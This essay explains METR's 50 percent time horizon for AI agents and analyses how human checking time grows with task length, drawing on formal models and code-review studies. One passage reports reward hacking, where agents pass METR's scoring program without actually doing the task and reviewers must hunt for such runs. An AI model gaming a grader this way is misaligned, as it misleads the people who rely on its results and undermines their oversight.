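# How the cost of checking AI work grows with task length, and what a 50 percent time horizon says about usefulness

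## What does a 50 percent time horizon measure?

The 50 percent time horizon measures how capable AI agents are. An agent is an AI model that works through many steps with tools, such as running code, before it delivers a result. The horizon is given in human time, so an agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person two hours. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, introduced the measure in March 2025. Its chart of horizons rising from one model to the next is now probably the best-known picture of AI progress, and forecasters often extend the trend to guess when an agent could do a month of work by itself.

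In METR's tests, a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Someone who gives an agent a real task has to check the result themselves, and the horizon doesn't include the time this takes. That time matters a great deal when the agent succeeds only half the time. If a day's work takes ten minutes to check, the agent is well worth using, because each failure wastes very little time. If the work takes a day to check, an agent with the same horizon is useless. So to judge an agent's usefulness from its horizon, you need to know how long checking takes and, since horizons keep growing, how checking time grows with the length of the task.

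### How METR arrives at the number

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures the length of a task. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and asks them to finish the task as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. One very slow attempt affects a geometric mean less than an ordinary average, which would make the tasks look about 25 percent longer. Where METR has no reliable human time, it mostly uses an expert's estimate.

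The agents then attempt the tasks. The suite METR used in early 2026 had about 230 tasks, ranging in length from one second to more than 20 hours, and an agent typically attempted each one six to eight times. Every attempt counts as either a pass or a fail.

METR next fits a curve to the passes and fails. It assumes that an agent's chance of success falls along an S-shaped (logistic) curve as the logarithm of task length rises. With L for task length, the formula that METR gives in a technical post of March 2026 works out as

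$$p(L) = \frac{1}{1 + (L/h)^{k}}$$

Here p is the chance of success, and h and k are two numbers that the fit chooses separately for each model so as to make the observed passes and fails as likely as possible. (METR writes β for k, but β has another job further on.) When L equals h the formula gives exactly one half, so h is the 50 percent horizon. The slope k sets how fast success drops away on either side. Solving for the length at which the agent succeeds with some other probability p gives

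$$L_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/k}$$

and for 80 percent the bracket is 1/4, so the 80 percent horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/k).

Real numbers help here. In December 2025 METR put the 50 percent horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80 percent horizon at just 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Put those two values into the formula and k comes out just under 0.6, which is a shallow curve. It predicts success on about 72 percent of one-hour tasks and still on about 43 percent of eight-hour tasks. Nothing dramatic happens at the horizon itself. (Both figures predate a correction of March 2026, which lowered the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent.)

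The 50 and 80 percent horizons are not fully independent. Thomas Kwa, a main author on METR's original study, points out that a curve with only two parameters cannot fit its top and its bottom separately, so an agent that gets better at very hard tasks can end up with a lower 80 percent horizon. In the March post, METR recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's horizons as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Removing its few failures on these easy tasks made the whole curve steeper, so the 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 even though the record had improved, while the 80 percent horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

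All of this depends on automatic grading. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones. According to the list, a program can score all of METR's tasks, which limits how open-ended they can be and how much judgment they need, and few of them punish a mistake. The chart does show agents passing longer and longer tasks of one particular kind, so Witkin goes too far when he concludes that it is close to worthless as a guide to automation. But he does identify what matters for the cost of checking, which is that METR chose tasks that take almost no effort to check.

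Tasks built for automatic grading still need a little human checking, because agents sometimes satisfy the scoring program without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. METR searches the runs for signs of it, partly with language models and partly by hand, and several human reviewers then go through the suspicious runs and settle the scores. An evaluation takes at least one to two weeks of calendar time, including delays from broken infrastructure and restarts. The time horizon does not include the hours people spend finding out which successes were real.

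### Why there is no 99 percent horizon

A user who would rather not check AI work at all wants a time horizon at a much higher reliability level than 50 or 80 percent. METR cannot supply one, according to Kwa. Failures are so rare at 99 percent reliability that he thinks a benchmark would need around 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length. Even then, an agent at exactly that level would fail only about three tasks per band. METR's early-2026 suite had about 230 tasks across all lengths. The tasks would also have to be very short for today's agents to pass 99 percent of them, and METR says such short tasks are hard to design and hard to time people on.

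The labels would also need an error rate well below 1 percent. Suppose 2 percent of the tasks are broken, so that correct solutions to them are marked as failures. Even a flawless agent would then score at most 98 percent, and its measured 99 percent horizon would be zero.

Putting 99 percent into the formula with the December figures for Opus 4.5 gives a horizon of about seven seconds. That number is not credible, because it extends a two-parameter curve into a region where the data are thin and a few odd failures determine the result. METR expects true horizons at high reliability to follow a trend similar to the 50 and 80 percent ones. They might, but both of those trends come from the same fits, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems. For now, users cannot determine from any horizon how long a task can be before it becomes unsafe to skip the check.

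### Common misreadings

The hours in a five-hour horizon measure how long a task takes a human, not how long an agent can run. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer steps, so an agent with a five-hour horizon might finish a five-hour task in one hour. This speed makes the checking problem worse, because the faster agents produce results, the larger the share of the total time spent checking them.

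The 50 percent figure is an average across tasks, and an agent's success rate on a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on around a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again therefore helps only with the mixed third. Users could skip checking the tasks that the agent always gets right, but they usually don't know in advance which tasks those are. On a new task of that length, the odds of success are still about even for a user who hasn't seen the result, even if someone who had watched six earlier attempts could predict it.

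METR uses "task" narrowly, to mean a coherent piece of work that nobody could easily split up. A thousand one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, and checking them takes a thousand small checks. Debugging a complicated system can be a single long task, because each fix exposes a new fault that makes sense only in light of the earlier ones. Whoever reviews that work may have to follow the same sequence.

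METR's testers start a task without prior knowledge of the project, so a "two-hour task" is one that takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours. Somebody who already knows the project may need far less time. The figures apply to software, machine learning and cybersecurity. When METR applied the method to visual computer use, such as clicking through screens, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. Kwa adds that a horizon of X hours does not mean that every task shorter than X hours can be delegated.

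### The figures in late 2026

METR's estimates became less certain as the agents improved. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated time horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR calculates such intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling the families of related tasks, the tasks and the attempts at random to see how much the estimate varies. A precise estimate requires both tasks that the agent can do and tasks that it can't, and Opus 4.6 had begun to solve some of the hardest ones available.

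The shortage of long tasks was an old problem. Most of the tasks used to estimate the original horizons took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). A larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, followed in January 2026. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 of its 33 models on it and found that the new values generally fell within the old intervals. Even this suite had no task longer than 30 hours, so small choices changed the highest values a lot. Excluding the publicly available tasks, for example, lowers Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. By May METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

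METR published its next big update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. It covers public models and the abilities that bear on AI research, which, according to the full title, "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing a report in MIT Technology Review, says the new suite has more open-ended tasks and tasks that should take people far longer than the original ones did. Models did worse on tasks that call for judgment than on coding.

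The headline values have mostly spread through the press. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information for the claim that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The figure is third-hand and deserves some caution, but it is broadly consistent with what METR staff had said before. Kwa wrote that horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after METR's original paper, or one doubling every three and a half months. The long-run trend in that paper was much slower, with one doubling every six to seven months. The faster pace therefore seems to have lasted, though the error bars are widest in this part of the chart.

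The "week" is even less certain. METR's March analysis found that 80 percent of expert estimates of a task's length are within a factor of four of the true value, and the longest estimates in any noisy list are likely to be too high. If the estimates for the new tasks are equally accurate, the real figure could easily be a couple of days.

Measurements from inside AI companies are much lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. This implies a 50 percent horizon of a few hours at most. At 80 percent success, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* estimates a horizon of about nine minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure upward for unclear tasks and faulty tools. Some of the gap may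 arise because METR bases its task lengths on generally skilled programmers, and an expert in a particular field can be as much as ten times faster. Naam argues that the gap is larger than that, at 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google. However, he compares the companies' figures with a METR-style horizon projected from a general capability index, so any error in that projection carries over to his ratios.

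### Adding the cost of checking

None of these figures includes the checker's time. Call that time V: the human hours needed to decide whether a result is fit to use. Repairing a bad result costs extra and does not count towards V. A simple way to tie V to the length of the task is a power law,

$$V = aL^{\beta}$$

With L and V in hours, a is the time it takes to check a one-hour task. The exponent β determines how checking time grows with task length. If β is 1, a task twice as long takes twice as long to check. The checking ratio, V/L, is the share that matters to a user. It equals aL^(β−1), so it rises with task length when β is above 1 and falls when β is below 1.

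Suppose that a one-hour task takes 12 minutes to check, so that a is 0.2, and let β be 0.7, 1 or 1.3. All four numbers are assumed rather than measured. The power law is also a simplification, because two tasks of the same length can differ enormously in how hard they are to check. The table gives the checking time, with the checking ratio in brackets. The last row is a working month, which Kwa counts as 167 hours.

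| Task length (L) | β = 0.7 | β = 1 | β = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 5 min (30%) | 3 min (20%) | 2 min (13%) |
| 1 hour | 12 min (20%) | 12 min (20%) | 12 min (20%) |
| 8 hours | 51 min (11%) | 1.6 h (20%) | 3.0 h (37%) |
| 40 hours | 2.6 h (7%) | 8 h (20%) | 24 h (60%) |
| 167 hours | 7.2 h (4%) | 33 h (20%) | 155 h (93%) |

The exponent barely matters for tasks of about an hour, so someone who has only used agents for small jobs couldn't tell which column applies to them. The columns differ by a factor of nine for tasks that take a working week, and by a factor of more than twenty for tasks that take a month.

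The ratio of checking time V to task length L also depends on whose hours are used for L. Suppose a reviewer spends an hour checking a task that took METR's freelancers eight hours. The ratio is one eighth using the freelancers' time, but if a colleague who knows the project could have done the task in two hours, the ratio for their employer is one half. If β is 1.3, V equals L at about 214 hours, or a little over five working weeks. For longer tasks, a person would need more time to check the agent's version than to do the task themselves.

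## Why might checking grow faster or slower than the task?

The value of β depends on what a reviewer has to look at. If the reviewer reads the whole result once and judges each piece by itself, β is 1. It is higher if the reviewer has to keep going back to earlier pieces or comparing pieces with each other, and lower if they can safely skip some. Most projects require some rereading or comparison and also allow some skipping.

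### Reasons for a β above 1

The parts of a project have to fit together. Two pieces of code can each be correct and still fail as a pair, for example because one gives distances in miles and the other expects kilometres. A project with n parts has n(n−1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for 10 parts and 4,950 for 100. If a reviewer had to rule out a clash in every pair, β would be about 2. In a sensible project most pairs don't interact, so a β of 2 is pessimistic.

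An early mistake can spoil everything that comes after it. If an agent drops the wrong rows while cleaning a dataset and then does two weeks' worth of analysis, the final charts may still look fine. To find the error, a reviewer has to trace a suspicious number back through the steps that produced it, and a longer project has both more numbers to trace and more steps behind each one. The MIT economist Catalini, in *Where Self-Improving AI is the Beginning of Infinity*, makes a similar point about new ideas, each of which depends on the previous one being correct.

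Checking along the way, the obvious remedy, can also take a lot of work. Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, model an agent that builds something in stages while a person reviews the draft after some of them. Each review covers the whole draft, so in the simplest version a review after stage s takes s units of checking. With a review after every second stage, a 10-stage project takes 2 + 4 + 6 + 8 + 10 = 30 units and a 100-stage project takes 2,550. A project ten times as long therefore needs 85 times as much checking, which gives a β of 1.93. Reviewing only the new stages would avoid this, but the reviewer might miss conflicts with earlier ones.

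Luo and Ding prove that, for a fixed number of reviews, the gaps between them should never shrink as the project goes on, which generally means reviewing more often at the start. They tested this on ten web pages, each built in ten stages with three reviews. Pages reviewed after stages 1, 3 and 6 had an average quality of 7.74 out of 10, compared with 6.58 for pages reviewed after stages 7, 8 and 9, and 4.36 for pages with no review. The early reviews also took less effort, 10 units instead of 24. When they repeated the experiment on the related-work sections of 40 research papers, early reviews again took less effort, but the timing hardly affected quality. Both experiments used AI models in place of human reviewers and measured effort by draft length or stage number. The results are some evidence for checking early, but they don't show how the hours people spend checking grow with task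 length.

A longer task also leaves more choices to the agent, which you then have to find and judge. Suppose your instructions settle 20 decisions. If the task has 25 decisions, the agent makes five of them without you. If a task ten times as long comes with the same instructions, the agent makes 230 out of 250, so you have 46 times as many choices to check. Once the agent is making almost every choice, the number you have to check grows roughly in proportion to the length of the task.

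A reviewer also needs time to understand the project, whereas people who do the work themselves gain that understanding as they go. This raises β if short tasks are small changes to something the reviewer already knows and long tasks produce something entirely new. But it can lower β if getting to know the project takes the same time whatever the agent did. For example, two hours spent learning a codebase is twice the length of a one-hour task but only 5 percent of a 40-hour one.

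### Reasons for a β below 1

People can avoid reading all of an AI's output if they already have tests for it. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how AI agents translated the 535,496 lines of code in Bun, a program for running JavaScript, into Rust in 11 days. Sumner, who created Bun, thinks the job would have taken a small team a full year. He couldn't have read the million or so new lines in 11 days, so he relied on Bun's existing test suite, which makes about a million automatic checks and works whatever language Bun is written in. He also used AI reviewers, and he spent most of the 11 days monitoring the process and reading samples of the output. If the small team had four people, 11 days is a little over 1 percent of their combined working time for the year.

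Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and made the model, so this account is not neutral. The 11 days also leave out the years of work on the tests. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, calls the test suite a crucial enabling factor. A translation is an unusually good case, because the old program already defines what the new one should do. A new product has no such suite, and if each new feature needs its own tests, the work of writing them and making sure they test the right thing grows with the project.

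A short specification can settle many details at once. For example, if a report must use metric units throughout, the reviewer can search for violations instead of deciding which units each number should use.

Sampling helps when a few errors are tolerable. If 300 random entries contain no errors, you can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of all the entries are wrong, whether there are ten thousand or ten million. The sample doesn't have to grow with the task, so β is close to 0. Sampling is much less useful if a single bad part would ruin the project. Checking half the parts finds the bad one half the time, and to be 95 percent sure of finding it you have to check 95 percent of them.

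Modular structure reduces the number of pairs that need checking. If each part connects to only three others, 100 parts have 150 connections instead of 4,950 pairs, and β returns to 1. Software testers also cover many pairs with each test. This works because errors in many types of systems appear only when a small number of factors interact, according to *Covering arrays from maximal sequences over finite fields* (2017). *A Review of Pair-wise Testing* (2016) attributes most faults in the field to single values or pairs of values.

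The savings can be enormous. Take a program with k settings that are each either on or off. *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (2026) gives the number of tests needed to try every combination of every pair of settings as the smallest N for which

$$k \leq \binom{N-1}{\lceil N/2 \rceil}$$

Six tests are enough for 10 settings, and by the same formula 10 tests are enough for 100.

You can judge some results purely by their effect. If all you want from a new warehouse layout is that orders leave faster, you can time the orders, however many decisions went into the layout.

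### Liang's model of human effort

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, argues that human effort grows in proportion to the task and that better agents won't change this. The model treats a task as a sequence of E small decisions and splits human effort H into four parts:

$$H = H_{\text{spec}} + H_{\text{verify}} + H_{\text{correct}} + H_{\text{decompose}}$$

These represent the effort of telling the agent what you want, checking its work, fixing its errors, and breaking the task into pieces it can handle. Only H_verify corresponds to the checking cost V.

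Liang assumes that a fraction ν of the decisions are novel, meaning that the agent can't predict from what it already knows how the person would want them made. The person has to spell these out, so specifying takes about νE. For checking, Liang reasons that the output grows with E and that any meaningful check has to inspect at least some fraction of it, which gives

$$H_{\text{verify}} \geq c_v \cdot E$$

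The constant c_v is smaller for an agent that people trust more. Liang adds that learning how far to trust an agent takes experience, which also grows with E.

For correcting, Liang imagines the agent's work as a random walk that drifts away from what the person intended. If each step adds a random error of typical size σ, the drift after E steps is around σ√E. To keep it below some tolerance δ, the person has to step in about every δ²/σ² steps. This interval doesn't depend on the length of the task, so a task twice as long needs twice as many interventions. Liang gives no separate derivation for decomposing and simply takes it to be proportional to E as well. The total is

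$$H = (\nu + c_v + c_c + c_d) \cdot E$$

A better agent makes the constants smaller but leaves the exponent at 1. This can still help a lot, since cutting the total from 1 to 0.1 raises productivity tenfold. But effort grows more slowly than the task only if all four constants are zero, and then it doesn't grow at all. Liang compares this to Amdahl's law, by which the part of a job that can't run in parallel limits how much extra processors can speed it up.

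The linear growth follows directly from Liang's assumptions, and Liang calls the sum "essentially bookkeeping". The simulations can't confirm it. They cover four kinds of agent on tasks of 10 to 5,000 decisions and produce exponents between 0.999 and 1.004, but the code adds a fixed amount of checking for every decision, so an exponent of 1 was built in. Liang acknowledges that the simulations only instantiate the model. The real-world evidence Liang cites includes METR's 2025 trial, in which experienced developers took 19 percent longer with AI tools. The trial doesn't compare short tasks with long ones, so it can at most help estimate the size of the coefficient.

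In one of the simulations, when the agent correctly guesses 99 percent of what the person wants, effort falls to 0.06 units per decision, and 0.05 of that is checking. So if each check still takes the same effort as agents get better at guessing, checking becomes most of the work left for people.

The model can be wrong in either direction. Its bound on checking is only a minimum, and the final sum quietly treats it as an exact value. Liang also assumes that decisions are roughly independent, which rules out clashes between parts from the start. If decisions interact, checking can grow much faster than E without violating the bound. For growth slower than E, at least one of these assumptions has to fail:

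| Assumption | How it could fail | What becomes cheaper | Growth, according to Liang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking requires inspection | A program or a formal proof checks the result | Verifying | Constant |
| Decisions are independent | One high-level instruction settles many details | Specifying | Slightly below linear, at least E^(1−ε) |
| The agent doesn't learn during the task | Each answer makes later wishes easier to predict | Specifying | log E, if novelty falls as 1/t |

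Only machine-checkable criteria reduce checking directly. Hierarchy and learning shorten the instructions, but somebody may still have to look at everything the agent did. A perfect test suite can reject a wrong answer, but the person still has to explain what they want. Liang thinks the prediction most likely to be wrong is that effort either grows linearly or stays constant, with nothing in between. Hierarchy seems a good reason to doubt that prediction, since nearly all large projects have some hierarchy.

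Liang's two remaining assumptions matter less for the exponent. The first is that a decision is either novel or routine. If an agent instead gets a decision right 70 percent of the time, people still have to deal with the other 30 percent, and effort stays linear. The second is that people know in advance what they want. Often they don't, which strengthens the case for linear effort. In Liang's example, an agent has $10,000 and the goal of building an app that earns $100,000 a year. You could check the result by looking at the revenue, unless you later realize that you also object to an app that is legally dubious or collapses after six months.

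The contrast between coefficient and exponent is also less discouraging if agents keep improving. Liang calculates that a person must check an agent that gets 95 percent of steps right every 4 steps for each stretch of work to have at least an 80 percent chance of being free of errors. The same formula gives every 22 steps at 99 percent and every 223 at 99.9 percent. If steps fail independently, as the formula assumes, the agent's 50 percent horizon grows in proportion to this interval, so a task at the horizon always needs about three checks. The total checking time at the horizon would then stay the same only if checking 223 steps took no longer than checking 4.

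### One check, however long the task

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) come close to assuming this in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*. In their model, a firm can hand an agent a chain of consecutive steps, and a worker checks only the output of the last one. A data scientist who checks a report spends the same time on it whether the agent only wrote the report or also ran the analysis behind it, so β is 0 for a single check.

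Longer chains still cost more, because they fail more often. If a check takes time t and the steps succeed with probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on, the worker retries until the chain succeeds and spends on average

$$\frac{t}{q_1 q_2 \cdots q_n}$$

If every step succeeds 99 percent of the time, a 10-step chain needs 1.1 checks on average and a 100-step chain needs 2.7. If every step succeeds 95 percent of the time, the 100-step chain needs about 170 checks.

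Demirer and colleagues give an example with three steps, which succeed 95, 30 and 90 percent of the time. Checking the last output takes 4 units of time per attempt, so the whole chain takes 15.6 units on average. Assigning each step separately to the human or the AI, whichever takes less time, would take 35.4 units, mostly because the first step takes 25 units either to do by hand or to check. Chaining saves that time because nobody checks the first step.

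The saving is real only if mistakes made earlier are visible in the final output. A reader can often spot a bad chart in a report but often can't tell that rows went missing during data cleaning. Demirer and colleagues note that they could have added a small checking cost for each extra step, and that chaining would still be worthwhile if this cost were low enough. The assumption that retries are independent is also weak. A worker who kept retrying the tasks that GPT-5 always failed in METR's tests would never finish.

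### When errors take time to show

The size of the output doesn't appear at all in the model by Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They define the cost of verifying a task as

$$c_H = w \cdot \frac{t_{fb}}{S}$$

where w is the reviewer's wage, S is the reviewer's experience, and t_fb is the feedback delay, the time it takes for the truth about a result to come out. A compiler reports some errors within milliseconds, while a venture capitalist may wait years to find out whether an investment was a good one. The delay makes checking expensive because whoever approved the result is responsible for any error that nobody has found yet. Experience reduces the cost because an expert can often predict how things will turn out.

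In a hypothetical example, a reviewer charges $100 an hour and has an experience factor of 10. Verification costs $400 if the delay is 40 working hours, and $20,000 if it is a working year of 2,000 hours. With the longer delay, using an expert who has twice the experience but charges three times as much raises the cost to $30,000, so hiring a more experienced reviewer can make verification more expensive. Catalini and colleagues count a task as verifiable only if this cost is below the most that anyone would pay to have it checked.

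In this model, β depends on how feedback delay changes with task length. A month-long translation of a program can be easy to verify if errors show up within minutes, while a one-hour investment decision can be very hard to verify. In *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, a summary of the work for MIT Sloan, Murray writes that checking becomes harder and often slower as systems take on longer and riskier tasks. This empirical claim is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the formula.

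Their cost also differs somewhat from V. It is an amount of money that includes the risk of waiting, whereas V counts only hours of work. Waiting a year for the outcome of a decision doesn't add to V, because the person waiting can do other things in the meantime. Catalini and colleagues also count a check as execution instead of verification once a program can perform it. Verification is then, by definition, whatever nobody has automated yet, which partly explains why it looks like such a persistent bottleneck in their model.

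### Ten parts or a hundred

Suppose a skilled person needs four hours for each part of a project, so a 10-part project takes 40 hours and a 100-part project takes 400. A reviewer needs six minutes to check one part and two minutes to check that two parts fit together. Running a fixed test suite and reading its report takes an hour. These times are invented. Here, β is the exponent relating checking time to task length between the two project sizes.

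| What the reviewer checks | 10 parts | 100 parts | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each part | 10 checks, 1 h | 100 checks, 10 h | 1 |
| Every pair | 45 checks, 1.5 h | 4,950 checks, 165 h | 2.04 |
| Only connected pairs, with three connections per part | 15 checks, 0.5 h | 150 checks, 5 h | 1 |
| A fixed test suite | 1 report, 1 h | 1 report, 1 h | 0 |

The method hardly matters for the small project, since every option takes between 30 and 90 minutes. For the large project, checking every pair takes 41 percent of the time a person would need to do the work, while the test suite takes 0.25 percent. A β of 0 is only right for the test suite if it is as thorough for 100 parts as for 10 and somebody else has already written it. If writing it takes 20 hours, the test suite is the slowest option for the small project but still much faster than checking every pair for the large one.

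A reviewer who runs the suite, reads every part and compares every pair needs 1.1 hours for one part, 3.5 hours for 10 and 176 hours for 100. This gives a β of 0.50 between one part and 10, but 1.70 between 10 and 100. β rises because the fixed hour for running the suite takes up most of the time on small projects, while comparing pairs takes up most of it on large ones. A β measured on short tasks can therefore be far too low for long ones, even if the measurement is accurate.

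### Which measurements would help

To tell these accounts apart, researchers would have to time people checking results from tasks of very different lengths. If task length only doubles, the increases in checking time predicted by a β of 0.7 and a β of 1.3 differ by a factor of just 1.5, which variation between tasks could easily hide. If task length goes from half an hour to 32 hours, they differ by a factor of 12.

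Reviewers also have to be equally thorough on short and long tasks. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a checking cost that rises with thoroughness, possibly more and more steeply, because reviewers find the obvious errors first and finding the rest can mean redoing calculations or asking an expert. If reviewers skim long results, checking time will seem to grow slowly only because the checks are less thorough. Researchers could plant known errors and compare reviewing times only where reviewers find the same share of them.

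With data like that, clashes between parts would show up as a β that rises towards 2 as tasks get longer. If Liang is right, the checking ratio should be the same at every length, and a better agent should lower it by the same proportion at each one. If Demirer and colleagues are right, the time per check should stay flat while the number of rejected attempts rises. If feedback delay is what matters, length should make no difference among tasks with the same delay. To test that, researchers would need to include long tasks whose errors show quickly and short tasks whose errors show late. It would also help to compare modular and tangled projects of the same length, and to record separately the hours reviewers spend understanding the project, writing tests, inspecting the result and fixing it.

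## How does review effort grow with the size of code and documents?

Programmers have kept records of code reviews since the 1970s, but most of these records are hard to use for measuring β. They usually include the calendar time a review took or the number of problems found. Few include the hours reviewers worked, and almost none include the problems they missed.

### Hours, days and defects

The checking cost V includes only working hours, but researchers often measure elapsed time because code-hosting sites already store the dates. A change can wait two days for a review that takes 20 minutes. Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) measured both separately in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections in Large Scale*, which followed 88 code inspections over 18 months at Lucent, a telephone equipment maker. They randomly varied the number of reviewers, the number of sessions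 and whether the code's author had to fix known defects between sessions. None of these factors significantly changed how well the inspections found defects, but some combinations greatly increased the elapsed time.

Counts of defects are also hard to interpret, because a long list can mean a thorough reviewer or a careless programmer. The share of defects that the reviewer found would be a better measure, but calculating it requires knowing the total. Porter and colleagues considered three ways to estimate that total. Assuming the same number of defects per thousand lines everywhere is easy but inaccurate. Following the code through testing and into use is more accurate, but it gives an answer only long after the project ends. The third method uses the overlap between two reviewers. If one finds 10 defects, the other finds 8, and 4 are the same, then the second reviewer caught 40 percent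 of the first one's defects. This suggests that the second reviewer's 8 defects are about 40 percent of the total, which would be about 20. The method didn't work at Lucent, because reviewers often found completely different defects.

Many of the defects that reviewers find also have little to do with whether the program works. In *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, Mäntylä and Lassenius classified 759 defects from industrial and student reviews. For 75 percent of them, the fix made the code easier to understand or change without affecting what it visibly did.

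The biggest problem is that reviewers may skim larger changes, which makes review time grow more slowly with size than it would at a constant pace. Suppose a reviewer spends one hour on a 200-line change and two hours on a 2,000-line change. Review time then grows with the number of lines to the power of only 0.3, because the reviewer has sped up from 200 lines an hour to 1,000. At the original pace, the large change would have taken ten hours, and the exponent would be 1.

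### Code written by people

Lucent's inspections followed a method that Michael Fagan developed at IBM in the 1970s, in which several people read the same code separately and then usually meet to collect the defects. Porter and colleagues write that a typical release of one telephone switch had about half a million new or changed lines and could need roughly 1,500 inspections, each with four or more participants. The average inspection therefore covered about 330 lines. If the pieces stay that size and each gets the same attention, twice as much code takes twice as many hours, so the exponent is 1. This excludes any time spent checking for conflicts between pieces.

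Other companies review larger pieces of code at once. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* summarizes a study of 2,500 reviews at Cisco, in which 50 developers checked 3.2 million lines over ten months. The study comes from SmartBear, which sells the review software Cisco used. Reviewers found far fewer defects per thousand lines once a review covered more than 200 lines. SmartBear recommends reviewing at most 400 lines at once, at no more than 500 lines an hour, and stopping after about an hour because concentration fades.

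If you follow that advice, a 400-line change takes about an hour and a 4,000-line change takes ten one-hour sessions, so the exponent is 1 again. Cisco's developers apparently didn't follow it. Their average review covered 1,280 lines, although a few very large reviews may account for much of that. Defects may also have dropped partly because large changes often contain a lot of routine code with little to get wrong. The article doesn't separate this effect from skimming, and it gives no exponent for the hours that the software recorded.

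*Evaluating a Causal Model of Review Factors in an Industrial Setting* (Laitenberger, Leszak and colleagues, 1999) analyzed 340 reviews at a Lucent site in Nuremberg, including 145 of specifications, 94 of designs and 101 of code. The data for each review included the size in pages or lines, the total time reviewers spent preparing, and the number of defects reported. For both documents and code, size had only a limited influence on preparation time, and the number of defects found depended mainly on preparation time.

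Reviewers seem to skim long specifications. If they spend little extra time on a long specification, and the defects they find depend on the time they spend, they probably miss more than in a short one. Laitenberger and colleagues expected an exponent between 0 and 1, but they compare standardized coefficients, which aren't exponents. A low coefficient can mean that time rises slowly with size, or that it rises quickly with a lot of random variation around the trend.

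The Nuremberg site also provides a rough checking ratio. Reviews usually took 12 to 18 percent of all development effort, or 14 to 22 percent of the time spent on everything else, which is close to the 20 percent assumed for a one-hour task in the first table above. However, "everything else" includes testing and other work besides producing the thing under review, and an overall average can't show how the ratio changes with length.

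The first two exponents in the table come from *Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects* (Rigby, German and colleagues, 2014), a study of reviews by email in six large projects, including Linux and the Apache web server. The researchers measured elapsed time from the message that proposed a change to the last reply, and they counted an issue each time a reviewer interrupted the quoted code with a comment. The other exponents follow from simple arithmetic.

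| Quantity | Exponent in lines changed | Effect of ten times as many lines |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0.13 | 1.35 times as long |
| Issues discussed | 0.17 | 1.5 times as many |
| Issues discussed per line | −0.83 | 85 percent fewer |
| Reading time at a fixed pace | 1 | 10 times as long |

These exponents are very low, and 0.13 is not a good estimate of β. According to Rigby and colleagues, doubling a change from 17 to 34 lines adds 1.8 hours of elapsed time. At SmartBear's pace of 400 lines an hour, reading the extra 17 lines takes under three minutes, so nearly all of the 1.8 hours must be waiting and discussion. Their regression also holds the number of reviewers fixed, so if larger changes attract more reviewers, total hours rise faster than the exponent implies.

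The fall in issues per line is harder to explain away. If a change ten times as long has ten times as many defects, and reviewers raise only 1.5 times as many issues, they are catching a much smaller share. The true fall is probably smaller than 85 percent, because changes that got no response didn't count as reviews. Every review therefore had at least one issue, and the typical review had only one or two, which makes small changes look better reviewed per line than they are. The projects also require small, self-contained changes, with a median of between 11 and 32 lines, so there is little evidence about large ones.

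Practitioners tend to believe in much steeper growth. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) quotes, as anecdotal evidence, the contributor's guide to Google's browser project Chromium: "Review time often increases exponentially with patch size." The word "exponentially" is probably not literal. But the guide may well be describing the time a careful review takes, while Rigby and colleagues measured the reviews that people actually do.

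At the other extreme, *DeputyDev* (2025) reports correlations of 0.004 to 0.095 between lines changed and review time in a company experiment. A low correlation doesn't imply a low exponent, because the correlation measures how closely the points follow a line, while the exponent measures how steep the line is. If working time doubled whenever a change doubled in size, its exponent would be 1, but the correlation between size and total review time could still be tiny if reviewers took anywhere from an hour to a week to start.

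The number of comments seems to reflect the work in a review better than the review's duration does. *An Empirical Study on the Amount of Changes Required for Merge Request* (2025) examines how many lines developers had to change during review in four projects hosted on GitLab. That number has a correlation of 0.42 to 0.48 with the duration of the review and 0.64 to 0.71 with the number of comments. The study measures rework, though, and a large change can need very little of it.

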